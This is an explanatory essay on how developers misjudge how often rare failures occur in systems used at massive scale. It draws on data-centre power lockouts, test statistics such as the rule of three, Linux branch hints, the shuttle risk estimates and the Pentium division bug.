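# How developers misjudge the frequency of rare failures in systems used at massive scale

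## Why a rare failure becomes a daily event at scale

A rare failure is a crash, wrong answer or harmful act that a system produces in only a tiny share of its uses. Developers estimate that share before release, mostly from tests, and decide whether it is acceptable. A fault that occurs once in ten million uses hardly matters in a machine that runs a few thousand times in its life. But large web services, car fleets and chatbots run millions or billions of times a day, so the same fault can occur daily even if no test ever produced it. Estimating how often such faults will occur is part of reliability engineering, the study of how and how often things break, and developers have got these estimates wrong in several ways.

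### The generator that would not connect

James Hamilton (2012), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, opened a talk with the line "At scale the incredibly rare is commonplace". One of his examples concerns switchgear, the equipment that selects a data centre's power source. When the public supply fails, batteries power the servers for a few minutes. After five to ten seconds, the switchgear starts a backup generator, waits for its output to settle and switches the servers to it.

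This works nearly every time. Occasionally, though, the control software mistakes a voltage disturbance accompanying the outage for a short circuit inside the building. A real short could wreck a generator connected to it, so the software keeps the generator disconnected, and it runs without supplying power while the batteries drain. In one case Hamilton describes, a transformer failed at a regional substation at 10:41 p.m., the software wrongly detected a fault inside the data centre, and by about 10:53 the batteries were running out one after another.

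Most data centres never see a false lockout. Hamilton, working at much larger scale, saw two, each after a car knocked an aluminium street-light pole across two phases of the power line. He also blamed a false lockout for an outage at a large American airline in the summer of 2016, and the details fit Delta. Delta Air Lines (2016) reported 2,300 cancelled flights and about $100 million in lost revenue. That was roughly 1 percent of a quarter's revenue, according to the Star Tribune's *System outage at Delta cost the airline $100 million in revenue* (2016).

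The cause of Delta's outage is less certain than its cost. *Second Airline Equipment Failure Points to IT Issue* (2016), from the aviation outlet AIN, gave two explanations. The local utility blamed Delta's switchgear. Delta said there was a small fire in a power switch, after which critical systems did not move to their backups. About 300 of some 7,000 data-centre components turned out to be wrongly configured for backup power. By Delta's account, the airline had a latent fault, which is a defect already present in a system but not yet triggered.

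### From a rate to a count

The failure rate, p, is the probability that one use of a system ends in a particular kind of failure. A use may be a request to a server, a message to a chatbot, a mile driven or a day of operation. Exposure, n, is the number of uses being considered. The expected count, n × p, is the average number of failures over that exposure.

By Hamilton's figures, about 3 percent of servers fail in a year. A single server would therefore run for more than 33 years between failures, on average, but a data centre with 64,000 servers loses more than five a day. *Rare things become common at scale* (2014), an essay on running the web-hosting company WP Engine, gives a rate of one fatal failure per server every three years, which comes to about one a day across a thousand servers.

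How often a fault occurs depends on both its probability and the number of chances it has to occur. In *One in a million is next Tuesday* (2004), a Microsoft programmer recalls hunting a bug in the operating system DOS 4 when he was fresh from college. He had found a possible cause, but thought it would take a one-in-a-million chance. Gordon Letwin, the system's architect, answered, "In our business, one in a million is next Tuesday". Letwin was thinking of the processor, which ran at 4.77 million cycles a second. The programmer may well have estimated the probability correctly, but he had not considered how many chances the fault had to occur. If the risky moment comes up only twelve times a second, a one-in-a-million fault occurs about once a day.

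Suppose a chatbot fails on average once in every 10 million messages and handles a billion messages a day. It would be expected to fail 100 times a day, or roughly once every 14 minutes. The failure rate is invented, but the volume is realistic. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

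Suppose the developer ran 10,000 tests before release. The chance that a single test passes is 1 − p. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the failure in the example:

| Uses | Expected count | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
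| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | practically certain |

If a system fails once in every ten million uses and is used a billion times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Yet 10,000 tests before release would have only about one chance in a thousand of showing the failure, and even ten million tests would miss it more than a third of the time. A tail failure is one so rare that the tests run before release would probably not show it. How rare it must be depends on the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, any failure rarer than about 1 in 14,000 is a tail failure.

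*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a gap of about this size as normal for language models, which are evaluated on hundreds to thousands of queries but receive billions a day after release.

Personal experience is no better a guide than a small test. Someone who sends the chatbot twenty messages a day would wait about 1,400 years, on average, to see the failure. *Rare things become common at scale* uses the same reasoning to explain why people complain about a company every day even though most of its customers have never had a problem with it.

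### What a clean test run leaves open

Say that all 10,000 tests pass. The failure rate need not be zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could still be. The upper bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence, usually 95 percent. For a clean run, that is the rate at which so lucky a result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

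Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) took the rule from a 1983 paper by James Hanley and urged their fellow surgeons to use it, because some were claiming operations with no deaths or complications. They collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. Depending on the series, these results were still compatible with anything from 4 such outcomes in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

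If the chatbot completes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, that rate would produce 300,000 failures a day. The true count in the example is 100, and the test result is consistent with both figures. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million tests without a failure, and for some systems the failure rates that matter are so low that testing for them would take years.

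An upper bound on a failure rate is a poor forecast, because the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent for X-ray images, given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of serious reactions at 1.8 percent, but the older agent had caused them in only 0.15 percent of patients. Winkler and his colleagues assumed that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, then updated on the 167 patients. Their best estimate was 0.022 percent, about one-eightieth of the upper bound. That estimate is reliable only if the starting assumption is sound, and a developer with a wholly new kind of system may not be able to make such an assumption.

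Using a deliberately high estimate of one risk is not always cautious, because it can understate a more serious one. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in a trial screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-alarm rate, her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 percent. With Winkler and his co-authors' best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3 percent, about three times as high.

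The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. Tests are not independent when one defect causes many failures together.

### The mix of real use

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, designed a testing method around the second condition. A program's operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions it meets in real use, with their frequencies. Testers draw test cases in proportion to the profile, record how long the program runs between failures, and continue until the estimated failure rate is low enough at the chosen confidence level. Musa and Ackerman measured exposure as total processor time across every machine running the program, since "a piece of software that is never executed never fails". If neither the software nor the profile changes, the expected number of failures grows in proportion to that time, the same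 relationship as n × p in different units.

The profile matters because the overall failure rate is an average of the failure rates on each kind of input, weighted by how often each kind occurs. Suppose the chatbot's failure occurs only in very long conversations, which supply 1 message in 10,000, and that the model fails on 1 in 1,000 of those messages. The overall rate is then 1 in 10 million. Ten thousand tests in the right proportions would contain about one message from a very long conversation, and a test set of short questions would contain none. If these conversations become more common and supply 1 message in 100, the overall rate rises a hundredfold and the daily count of failures goes from 100 to 10,000, even though the model has not changed.

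With language models, the chance of failure differs from prompt to prompt. Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probability, the chance that a model produces a given unwanted behaviour when it answers a particular prompt once. If the prompts have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and the expected number of failures is the sum of the probabilities. A few bad prompts can account for most of that sum. Jones and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why tests miss failures. The test prompts may differ from the real ones, and there are vastly more real prompts than test prompts, even when both come from the same distribution.

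### Four errors, and a decision

A forecast of the daily count can go wrong in four ways, each of which needs a different repair.

The developer may have the wrong failure rate. If a system is used a billion times a day, someone who reads 10,000 clean tests as evidence for a rate of 1 in a billion expects one failure a day, but there will be about 100 if the true rate is 1 in 10 million. Better inference from the tests, or many more tests, would help correct this error.

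Developers who know the exact failure rate can still badly misjudge the number of failures if they misjudge how much the system will be used. Tech Edition (2025) reported that ChatGPT went from 1 billion prompts a day in December 2024 to more than 2.5 billion the following year. At a constant failure rate, a forecast of 100 failures a day that was correct in December would have been too low by more than 150 within months. New users account for only part of such growth. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people in a sample of accounts sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, so multiplying expected sign-ups by the number of messages new users send would also give too low a forecast.

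In the case of the long conversations, the tests use the wrong mix of inputs. This makes the estimated overall failure rate wrong, and running more of the same tests will not fix it, because the developer doesn't know enough about the users.

Finally, there may be a kind of failure that nobody listed. An operator who has never heard of a generator lockout has no estimate of how often one happens, and can't calculate it from the listed failures. Tests help only if their designers thought to check for the right thing, or if the failure is too obvious to miss.

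After release, developers need records of both use and failures to tell whether they misjudged the failure rate, the amount of use or the mix of inputs. Musa and Ackerman suggested building usage meters into products so that customers could report how much they had used the software and what had gone wrong. Suppose developers expected 100 failures a day from 1 billion messages, but 250 occurred. If there were 2.5 billion messages, the developers had the right rate but underestimated use. If there were 1 billion, they misjudged the rate or the mix, and a breakdown by kind of input can show which. Small differences from the forecast can be due to chance. If failures are independent and 100 are expected each day, most days will have between 80 and 120, so a single day with 112 is no sign of a misjudgement.

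A developer who forecasts 100 failures a day, decides to release anyway and then gets 100 has made none of these errors. Accepting a known risk can be reasonable. Musa and Ackerman advised choosing the failure rate at which the combined cost of testing and failures is lowest, and that rate is seldom zero. But accepting a risk can also leave someone else worse off. The switchgear makers knew about false lockouts. They told Hamilton that there was no economical way to detect real short circuits without some false alarms, and one refused to remove the lockout even when his side offered to bear any damage to the equipment.

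A generator costs about $750,000, so an airline that loses $100 million to one false lockout has lost the price of more than 130 generators to protect one. Amazon had enough sites to justify writing its own control software, which keeps the servers powered at some risk to the generator. The manufacturer knew about the failure and chose to accept it based on a judgement about cost. A customer who bought the same switchgear without knowing about the lockout would not have listed this outage as a possible failure.

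## How well developers judge how often something happens

When tests show no failures, developers often guess the failure rate in deciding whether to release a system. Researchers have checked such guesses by programmers, students and rocket engineers, but they have hardly ever checked engineers' forecasts of rare failures in systems about to go into heavy use, which matter most here.

### Guesses written into Linux

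The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, contains an unusual record of programmers' guesses about how often conditions are true. At a branch, a program does one thing if a condition is true and another if it is false. A kernel programmer can mark the condition "unlikely" if they expect it to be false nearly every time, or "likely" if they expect it to be true nearly every time. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, then keeps the instructions for the expected path together so that the processor has less to fetch from memory. VMware's *When Likely is Likely to be Unlikely*, by the kernel developer Steven Rostedt, reports that well-chosen marks made the kernel's own tracing tool as much as 20 percent faster.

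In *trace*, a message to the kernel's mailing list, Rostedt (2008) proposed a profiler that counts, for almost every mark, how often the condition went as the programmer expected and how often it did not. On his machine, 77 "unlikely" marks were wrong more than 25 percent of the time, the threshold he used to pick out bad ones.

A mark reached the 25 percent threshold when it was wrong in only 20 percent of executions, because Rostedt's code divided wrong guesses by right guesses instead of by all guesses. One mark in the scheduler, which decides what program runs next, was right 152,290 times and wrong 49,467 times. His code reported 32 percent, but the true share was 24.5 percent. Rostedt corrected the formula in *tracing*, the version that entered the kernel, and in a new run 71 "unlikely" marks were still above 25 percent.

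Something that happens a quarter of the time is still unlikely in the ordinary sense, so some of these programmers were right about which outcome was less common, but many were not. Rostedt's 2008 message lists 20 of the 77 marks, and in 13 of them the "unlikely" outcome was the more common one. In one case it happened 66,013 times out of 67,620, though another of the 20 listed branches had run only once. Neither message gives the total number of marks, so we can't use the 77 to calculate an error rate for kernel programmers.

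Rostedt (2026), in *arm64*, reported from his yearly run on a workstation and a server that many "likely" and "unlikely" marks were still wrong. He said that some developers had made bad assumptions, and that elsewhere the code had moved around, so that new branches sent later ones the opposite way. A third cause is mistyping, as one author told Rostedt that he had written "unlikely" when he meant "likely". *Misexpect*, part of the documentation for the widely used LLVM compiler, lists the same three causes and describes a warning that compares programmers' marks with measured counts.

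Only the bad assumptions are errors of judgement. Rostedt describes an "unlikely" mark that was right until someone added an earlier check that filtered out 90 percent of the ordinary cases. Most of the cases that still reached the mark were exceptions, so the "unlikely" outcome now occurred about 90 percent of the time. This could happen without exceptions becoming more frequent, because fewer ordinary cases were reaching the mark.

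Programmers chose some marks to speed up the case they cared about, rather than to predict which case was more common. The kernel can keep an audit log of requests from programs, and its programmers marked auditing as unlikely because people who switch it off want speed. On one of Rostedt's machines, which had auditing on, the mark was wrong all 766,059 times, but he still considers it correct. A reader in LWN's *Comments on "Likely unlikely()s"* (2010) gives another example. A program waiting for a lock usually finds it still taken, but a programmer may mark that outcome unlikely so that the program proceeds as fast as possible once the lock is free.

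The profiler is also sometimes wrong. In *incorrect unlikely() and likely() cleanups*, Rostedt (2010) posted results whose worst line had no right guesses and 366,631,256 wrong ones, but that line came from a condition that never varied and that the compiler ignored. After going through the list, he proposed changes in ten places.

Another objection is that one developer's machines do not represent everyone's. Leitao (2024), in *mm*, answers this for a single mark, which was wrong every time on 200 hosts running web servers. In *blk-rq-qos*, he found the same on servers at Meta for checks on a feature that may be on by default. However, he chose these marks because they had failed, and they might do well on machines with other settings.

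Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that programmers can judge how rare a failure is, because "unlikely" covers both 1 in 10 and 1 in 10 million. In the 2008 run, a mark on a routine error check was right all 2,988 times. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with errors as often as once in 1,000 checks. The programmer knew which outcome was normal, which is much easier than knowing how rare the other one is. *Semi-static Conditions in Low-latency C++ for High Frequency Trading* (2023) calls programmers "notoriously poor at predicting branches", which is a stronger claim than Rostedt's counts support.

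### Watching a system and reading about it

Psychologists have studied judgements of rare events much more thoroughly, mostly with students and small bets. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and clicked each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for money.

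One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent took it. Only 28 percent of those who had learned them by clicking did, so most of that group behaved as if the big loss hardly mattered.

The median student clicked 15 times per problem, across both buttons, and 78 percent of the samples contained the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. This happens because the samples are small, and it gets worse as the event gets rarer. Suppose 1,000 engineers each watch 500 trials of a system whose failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and each uses the share of failures they saw to estimate that rate. Each engineer has about a 61 percent chance (0.999^500) of seeing no failures and estimating the rate as zero.

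| Failures seen in 500 trials | Engineers, out of 1,000 | Their estimate of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 606 | 0 |
| 1 | 303 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 76 | 4 in 1,000 |
| 3 or more | 14 | 6 in 1,000 or higher |

Most of the engineers see no failures in their 500 trials and estimate too low, and the rest estimate at least twice the true rate. None of them can get it exactly right, because they would have to see half a failure. The average of their estimates should still be close to the true rate, since together they watch 500,000 trials and can expect to see 500 failures. They would therefore do better to pool their raw counts than to take a vote, in which the majority would say that the failure doesn't happen.

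Nobody in this example reasons badly, but researchers have long disagreed about whether the students did. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalyzed the original data and found that most choices made sense given what each student had seen. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them for probabilities. The answers closely followed the observed frequencies, with a median correlation of 0.97 and a typical error of 6 percentage points. That error is small for an event with a 20 percent chance, but it is sixty times the failure rate in the table. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that people neglect rare events by more than sampling error can explain.

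Many later experiments have also found the gap. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports that the choices of people who sample and people who read the odds differ by an average of 18.7 percentage points when one option is safe and the other risky, and by 7 points when both are risky. For events with a probability of 5 percent or less, the average gap is 13.3 points.

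It is uncertain how far this applies to engineering. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, give beta testing, in which users try software before its full release, as an example of learning from experience. But in the 2004 experiment, outcomes with a probability of up to 20 percent counted as rare, and the rarest had a probability of 2.5 percent. A failure that occurs once in 10 million uses is 250,000 times rarer than that outcome. The arithmetic in the table still applies at such rates, but people may not behave as the students did.

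People who read about a rare event tend to err the other way. The students who knew the odds chose as if a 10 percent chance of a large loss counted for more than 10 percent. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk, to describe this pattern. Someone can give the chance extra weight when choosing and still know that it is 10 percent. Descriptions can also raise people's estimates of the chance. Hertwig and Wulff cite an experiment in which people who had imagined events such as being arrested for armed robbery then rated them as more likely.

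If developers behave the same way, they could spend too much effort on a rare failure described in a vivid incident report and none on an equally frequent one that nobody on the team has seen. They may therefore overestimate how often some rare failures happen and underestimate others.

### One in a hundred, or one in a hundred thousand

Engineers and managers at NASA disagreed widely about how likely the space shuttle was to fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in January 1986, described their estimates in an appendix to its report. The estimated chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only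 one.

The engineers also disagreed with one another. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the main engines, estimated the chance of their failure at 1 in 10,000, and those at NASA's Marshall center estimated it at 1 in 300. A consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Management again estimated 1 in 100,000.

The managers' figure could not have come from the shuttle's flights. All 24 flights before the Challenger accident had returned safely, and for that record the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 8. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, or roughly 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Shuttles had also been returning with damage to the rubber seals that later failed on Challenger, and officials took each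 safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and ended the programme in 2011 with 2 losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5. If the failure rate had been the managers' 1 in 100,000 throughout, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' 1 in 100, it would have been 39 percent. The record rules out the managers' estimate, but two losses are too few to confirm the engineers', since any constant rate from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19 would fit at 95 percent confidence.

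The rate was probably not constant. In 2011 NASA analysts led by Teri Hamlin used the experience of three decades of flights to estimate the risk at different stages of the programme. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights, including Challenger's last, and about 1 in 90 by the end. At 1 in 10, the chance of losing one shuttle or none in the first 25 flights is about 27 percent, so the single loss is compatible with that rate. If Hamlin's team is right, the engineers who said 1 in 100 were too optimistic by a factor of ten, and the managers by a factor of ten thousand. The analysts had the benefit of hindsight. They knew that damage from falling insulating foam had destroyed Columbia, a threat that a forecaster in 1986 might not have listed.

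### Software engineers' own forecasts

Almost no one seems to have asked software engineers to estimate the rate of a rare failure before release and then compared their estimates with the rate observed afterwards. The closest experiments concern common errors.

Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, had business students build a two-year income forecast for a company selling microwave slow cookers, then asked each for the probability that the spreadsheet contained an error. The 35 students who worked alone estimated 18 percent on average, but 86 percent of them had made an error. Students who worked in groups of three estimated 13 percent, and 27 percent of their spreadsheets had an error. The groups were better calibrated because they made fewer errors, even though they were more confident than the students who worked alone. When Panko showed one class the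 results and asked the students who had worked alone to raise their hands if they thought they were among the few without an error, well over half did.

Experienced developers have done badly too. Panko describes a 1987 study by Polly Brown and John Gould in which nine of them built three spreadsheets each. All nine made errors, and 63 percent of the spreadsheets contained at least one. The developers had rated themselves "quite confident", four on a five-point scale, though that rating is hard to convert into a probability.

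Experience seems to help people judge odds when it comes with regular feedback. Expert bridge players, who see how each hand turns out and analyse it, judge their chances well. Blackjack dealers see just as many hands but have no reason to study them, and they judge the odds of their own game no better than lay people. Programmers can get feedback like the bridge players' on mistakes that show up in every code review. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million uses, feedback comes only after release, and only if someone counts the failures and reports the number to whoever made the forecast.

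In *Analyzing and Calibrating Risk Assessment by Software Developers*, Murakami, Tsunoda and Campos (2022) asked 69 professionals, with an average of 18 years of experience, how much two common problems would harm a software project. Developers who had often seen users fail to commit to a project rated the harm at 8.6 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for those who had rarely seen it. For poor staffing, how often developers had seen the problem made no clear difference. The first result resembles the students' neglect of what they had not seen, but the ratings concern severity, not frequency, and Murakami and colleagues had no project outcomes to check them against.

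### Misjudged, or tolerated

Developers might judge a failure rate correctly and still release the system, because fixing a rare failure would cost more than it saves. From outside, this looks the same as a misjudgement, since in both cases the system is released and the failures occur.

Suppose the chatbot that handles a billion messages a day fails once in 10 million messages, each failure costs 10 cents in support and lost goodwill, and a repair costs $20,000. The hundred failures a day cost $3,650 a year, so the repair doesn't pay for itself within a year. It would do so only if the chatbot failed at least once in about 1.8 million messages. A developer who knows the failure rate can therefore sensibly leave the fault alone, but if the true rate is six times the developer's estimate, the same reasoning leads to a year of failures that cost more than the repair.

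The Linux marks provide a partial test, because fixing one takes almost no work. Leitao's 2024 patch deleted one word from one line, and the kernel's maintainers accepted it. If they had known that the mark was always wrong on busy web servers, the work of removing it would have been no reason to keep it. The audit mark is an exception, because the developers who added it knew it would often be wrong and wanted it anyway.

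However, the profiler that finds bad marks slowed Rostedt's newest server so much that he considered running it for one week a year instead of three. A programmer who misjudges a frequency may therefore have made a deliberate and reasonable decision that checking the mark wasn't worth the trouble. The same may be true of developers who leave error-handling code untested.

Tolerance of errors can't explain the students' wrong answers in the spreadsheet study, because Panko asked them for a probability, and their answers were wrong however serious they thought an error would be. It is harder to tell whether NASA's managers misjudged the shuttle's risk or tolerated it. Feynman offered two explanations for their figure of 1 in 100,000: NASA wanted to assure the government of success to keep its funding, or the managers sincerely believed the figure and were badly out of touch with their own engineers.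 If the first explanation is right, the figure was not an estimate, and the managers may have had a worse number in mind and accepted it. A published figure is evidence of what an organisation believed only if the organisation had no other reason to publish it. The same caution applies to Intel's 1994 estimate for its flawed Pentium chip.

The argument from cost also depends on the failure rate. Suppose a reviewer notices a fault in the chatbot's code that 10,000 tests never triggered. Those tests don't rule out 300,000 failures a day, which would cost about $11 million a year, though the actual cost may be only $3,650 a year. A manager who decides against a $20,000 repair because the failure is rare is assuming a rate that the tests have not established.

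## When tests do not resemble real use

More tests give a better estimate of a failure rate, but only for inputs like the ones in the tests. In 1994 the chipmaker Intel knew quite accurately how often its Pentium processor got random divisions wrong, and announced that an average user would see one error in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, estimated one every 24 days. Neither company made a serious arithmetic mistake, but they made different assumptions about which numbers people divide and, more importantly, how often.

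### The Pentium division bug

A Pentium divides roughly as people do long division, one digit at a time. It chooses each digit by looking up the leading bits of the divisor and the remainder in a table with 2,048 possible entries. In the first Pentiums, five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. Most divisions never reach those entries. When one does, the chip gets a wrong digit that later steps can't correct, as Edelman showed in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (1997). The error is usually tiny, and the user gets no warning. Operators of large computer fleets later found other processor errors that also gave no warning.

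Intel found the bug in its tests in May 1994, according to *Intel's $475 million error*, a study of the chip's circuits. Intel considered it trivial but quietly corrected the design. That October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed wrong results in his research on prime numbers and made them public. Intel published its estimate within weeks, and on December 12 IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers.

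Gwennap described Intel's calculation in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (1994). Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely in both numbers being divided. About 1 in 9 billion such divisions goes wrong, and Intel had run more than a trillion test divisions with results that agreed with this rate. A trillion random divisions should produce about 114 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. Intel also assumed that the average spreadsheet user does 1,000 divisions a day. At that pace, 9 billion divisions take 9 million days, or about 24,600 years, a little less than the figure Intel announced.

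IBM Research (1994) changed both assumptions. Its analysts estimated that 1 in 100 million divisions would go wrong in the kind of sums people do with money. They also estimated that a spreadsheet does about 5,000 divisions a second while it recalculates, so someone who recalculates for 15 minutes a day does about 4.2 million. Combining the two companies' assumptions in every possible way gives four different average waits for an error:

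| Error rate | 1,000 divisions a day (Intel) | 4.2 million divisions a day (IBM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 billion (Intel) | 24,600 years | 5.9 years |
| 1 in 100 million (IBM) | 274 years | 24 days |

IBM's estimated error rate is 90 times Intel's, and its estimated number of divisions is 4,200 times Intel's. Multiplied together, these differences account for the whole gap between the two forecasts, a factor of about 380,000, and most of it comes from the number of divisions. If IBM had accepted that all bit patterns were equally likely and changed only the number of divisions, it would still have forecast an error about every six years. The Christian Science Monitor's *IBM Faces Limited Risk Halting Pentium Sales* reported both differences at the time.

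Intel's figure of 27,000 years was also for one person. Gwennap estimated that Intel had shipped 4 to 5 million flawed Pentiums. If 4.5 million owners each did 1,000 random divisions a day, together they would get about one wrong answer every two days. On IBM's assumptions, they would get about 190,000 a day. Many users are also far from average. According to Gwennap, some engineering programs did up to 100 million divisions a day, enough to produce an error every three months even at Intel's rate.

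### How ordinary sums produce risky divisors

On a flawed Pentium, a division can go wrong only if the divisor begins with one of five bit patterns followed by a run of ones. Numbers just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 begin this way, as do those numbers multiplied or divided by a power of two. In binary, 3 is 11, and a number just below it begins 10.111111, as it would begin 2.999999 in decimal. The best-known failing divisor, 3,145,727, is one less than 3 × 2^20. Dividing 4,195,835 by it and then multiplying the answer by it gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too low.

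Tim Coe, a designer of arithmetic circuits, reconstructed the Pentium's division method from its errors. He published his results because he thought Intel was disclosing only the most favourable fact about the bug, its error rate on random numbers. He estimated that about one in 200,000 divisions by numbers such as 2.9999995 fails.

Computers produce numbers like 2.9999995 from ordinary decimals, even though few people type such numbers into a spreadsheet. A computer can't store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly in binary, just as nobody can write out one-third exactly in decimal. It stores the nearest number it can, which is slightly too low for 4.1 and slightly too high for 1.1. As a result, 4.1 minus 1.1 gives 2.9999999999999996. The screen shows 3, but the stored number has a risky pattern that a 3 typed in directly doesn't have.

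IBM's analysts tried adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing short decimals such as prices. Between 1 in 250 and 1 in 3,000 of the results were risky divisors, and they took 1 in 1,000 as typical. A risky divisor still gives the right answer with most numerators, and they estimated that it would fail with about 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a failure rate of 1 in 100 million divisions. This could be too low for some calculations, because risky numerators also cluster near whole numbers. With 19.4 − 10.4 as the divisor and a numerator between 6 and 6.01, the analysts found that about 1 division in 1,000 failed.

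One of their examples is a contract that pays just under $81,920 after tax over 22.5 months. To convert the months to years, the program multiplies by 0.083333333, an approximation of one-twelfth, and gets slightly less than 1.875, or 15/8. The correct yearly pay is $43,690.67, but the Pentium gave $43,690.53.

Wolfram Research, which makes the mathematical program Mathematica, disputed IBM's argument in *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018), a reposting of notes from 1994. The company said IBM had shown only that simple sums produce the leading digits needed for an error. It had seen no evidence that such sums also produce the complicated patterns needed in later digits. Its own large set of tests had never hit the bug by chance, and no customer had reported hitting it in real work.

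Intel's assumption suits scientific work fairly well, because square roots and logarithms quickly produce numbers whose digits look random. But Mathematica usually multiplies by a reciprocal instead of dividing directly, which avoids many of the risky pairs of numbers, so its clean record is weak evidence that errors are rare in spreadsheets.

### The case against IBM's figure

IBM had a commercial reason to publish a high figure, because it was backing the PowerPC, a rival to the Pentium. IBM (1994) told customers that an office with 500 Pentium computers could see as many as 20 mistakes a day. Gwennap called IBM's halt in shipments a marketing ploy. The Independent reported that no other computer maker had stopped deliveries, and that IBM denied wanting to embarrass Intel.

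IBM's estimate of use was also generous. Gwennap pointed out that most spreadsheets recalculate in a fraction of a second, so hardly anyone would spend 15 minutes a day recalculating. He added that most of the divisions would be repeats, because only a few numbers change between recalculations.

Suppose a spreadsheet contains 1,000 divisions and recalculates them 4,200 times a day, but its numbers change only once a day. The chip does 4.2 million divisions a day, as IBM assumed, but only 1,000 different ones, as Intel assumed. Repeating a division gives the same result, so a wrong one would be wrong all 4,200 times that day. At IBM's error rate, the average is still one wrong division every 24 days, but the user would wait an average of 274 years for the first day with any errors. IBM's figure may therefore have been a fair average but a poor description of what most users could expect.

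Gwennap also argued that many more users would have noticed the errors if they were as common as IBM claimed. This argument is weaker because, as he says, the chip gives no warning and more than 80 percent of the errors come after the sixth digit.

### A different rate for every program

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, independently studied the Pentium bug and found that the error rate was "extraordinarily dependent on the application". His estimates in Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* ranged from 1 in 40 billion for random numbers to 1 in a few thousand for the most vulnerable programs. The rate for random numbers is lower than Intel's because it counts only errors large enough to show up in less precise arithmetic.

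Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, tested the Pentium with random programs instead of Intel's random numbers. He started with a collection containing only the number 1, then had the computer repeatedly add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers picked at random from the collection, adding each result to it. Of the first 50 million divisions, 12 went wrong. Later calculations used the wrong results, and soon after the thirteenth error this produced a burst of about 1,700 more wrong results without any new errors in the chip's arithmetic.

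He also divided whole numbers up to 100 by one another after subtracting a millionth from each. About 1 in 400 of these divisions was wrong by at least one part in a million.

| Kind of division | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Random numbers, larger errors only (Pratt) | 1 in 40 billion |
| Random numbers (Intel) | 1 in 9 billion |
| Sums with short decimals (IBM) | 1 in 100 million |
| Random programs starting from 1 (Pratt) | 1 in 4 million |
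| Whole numbers less a millionth (Pratt) | 1 in 400 |

Gwennap had called IBM's figure of 1 in 100 million an extreme upper bound, but some of Pratt's calculations failed far more often. But Pratt's random programs don't resemble anyone's bookkeeping, so his rates are no better than IBM's as forecasts for an average user. A good forecast would have needed a record of the divisions that real programs perform, and none of these studies had one. Edelman thought it might not be feasible to work out the risk to users.

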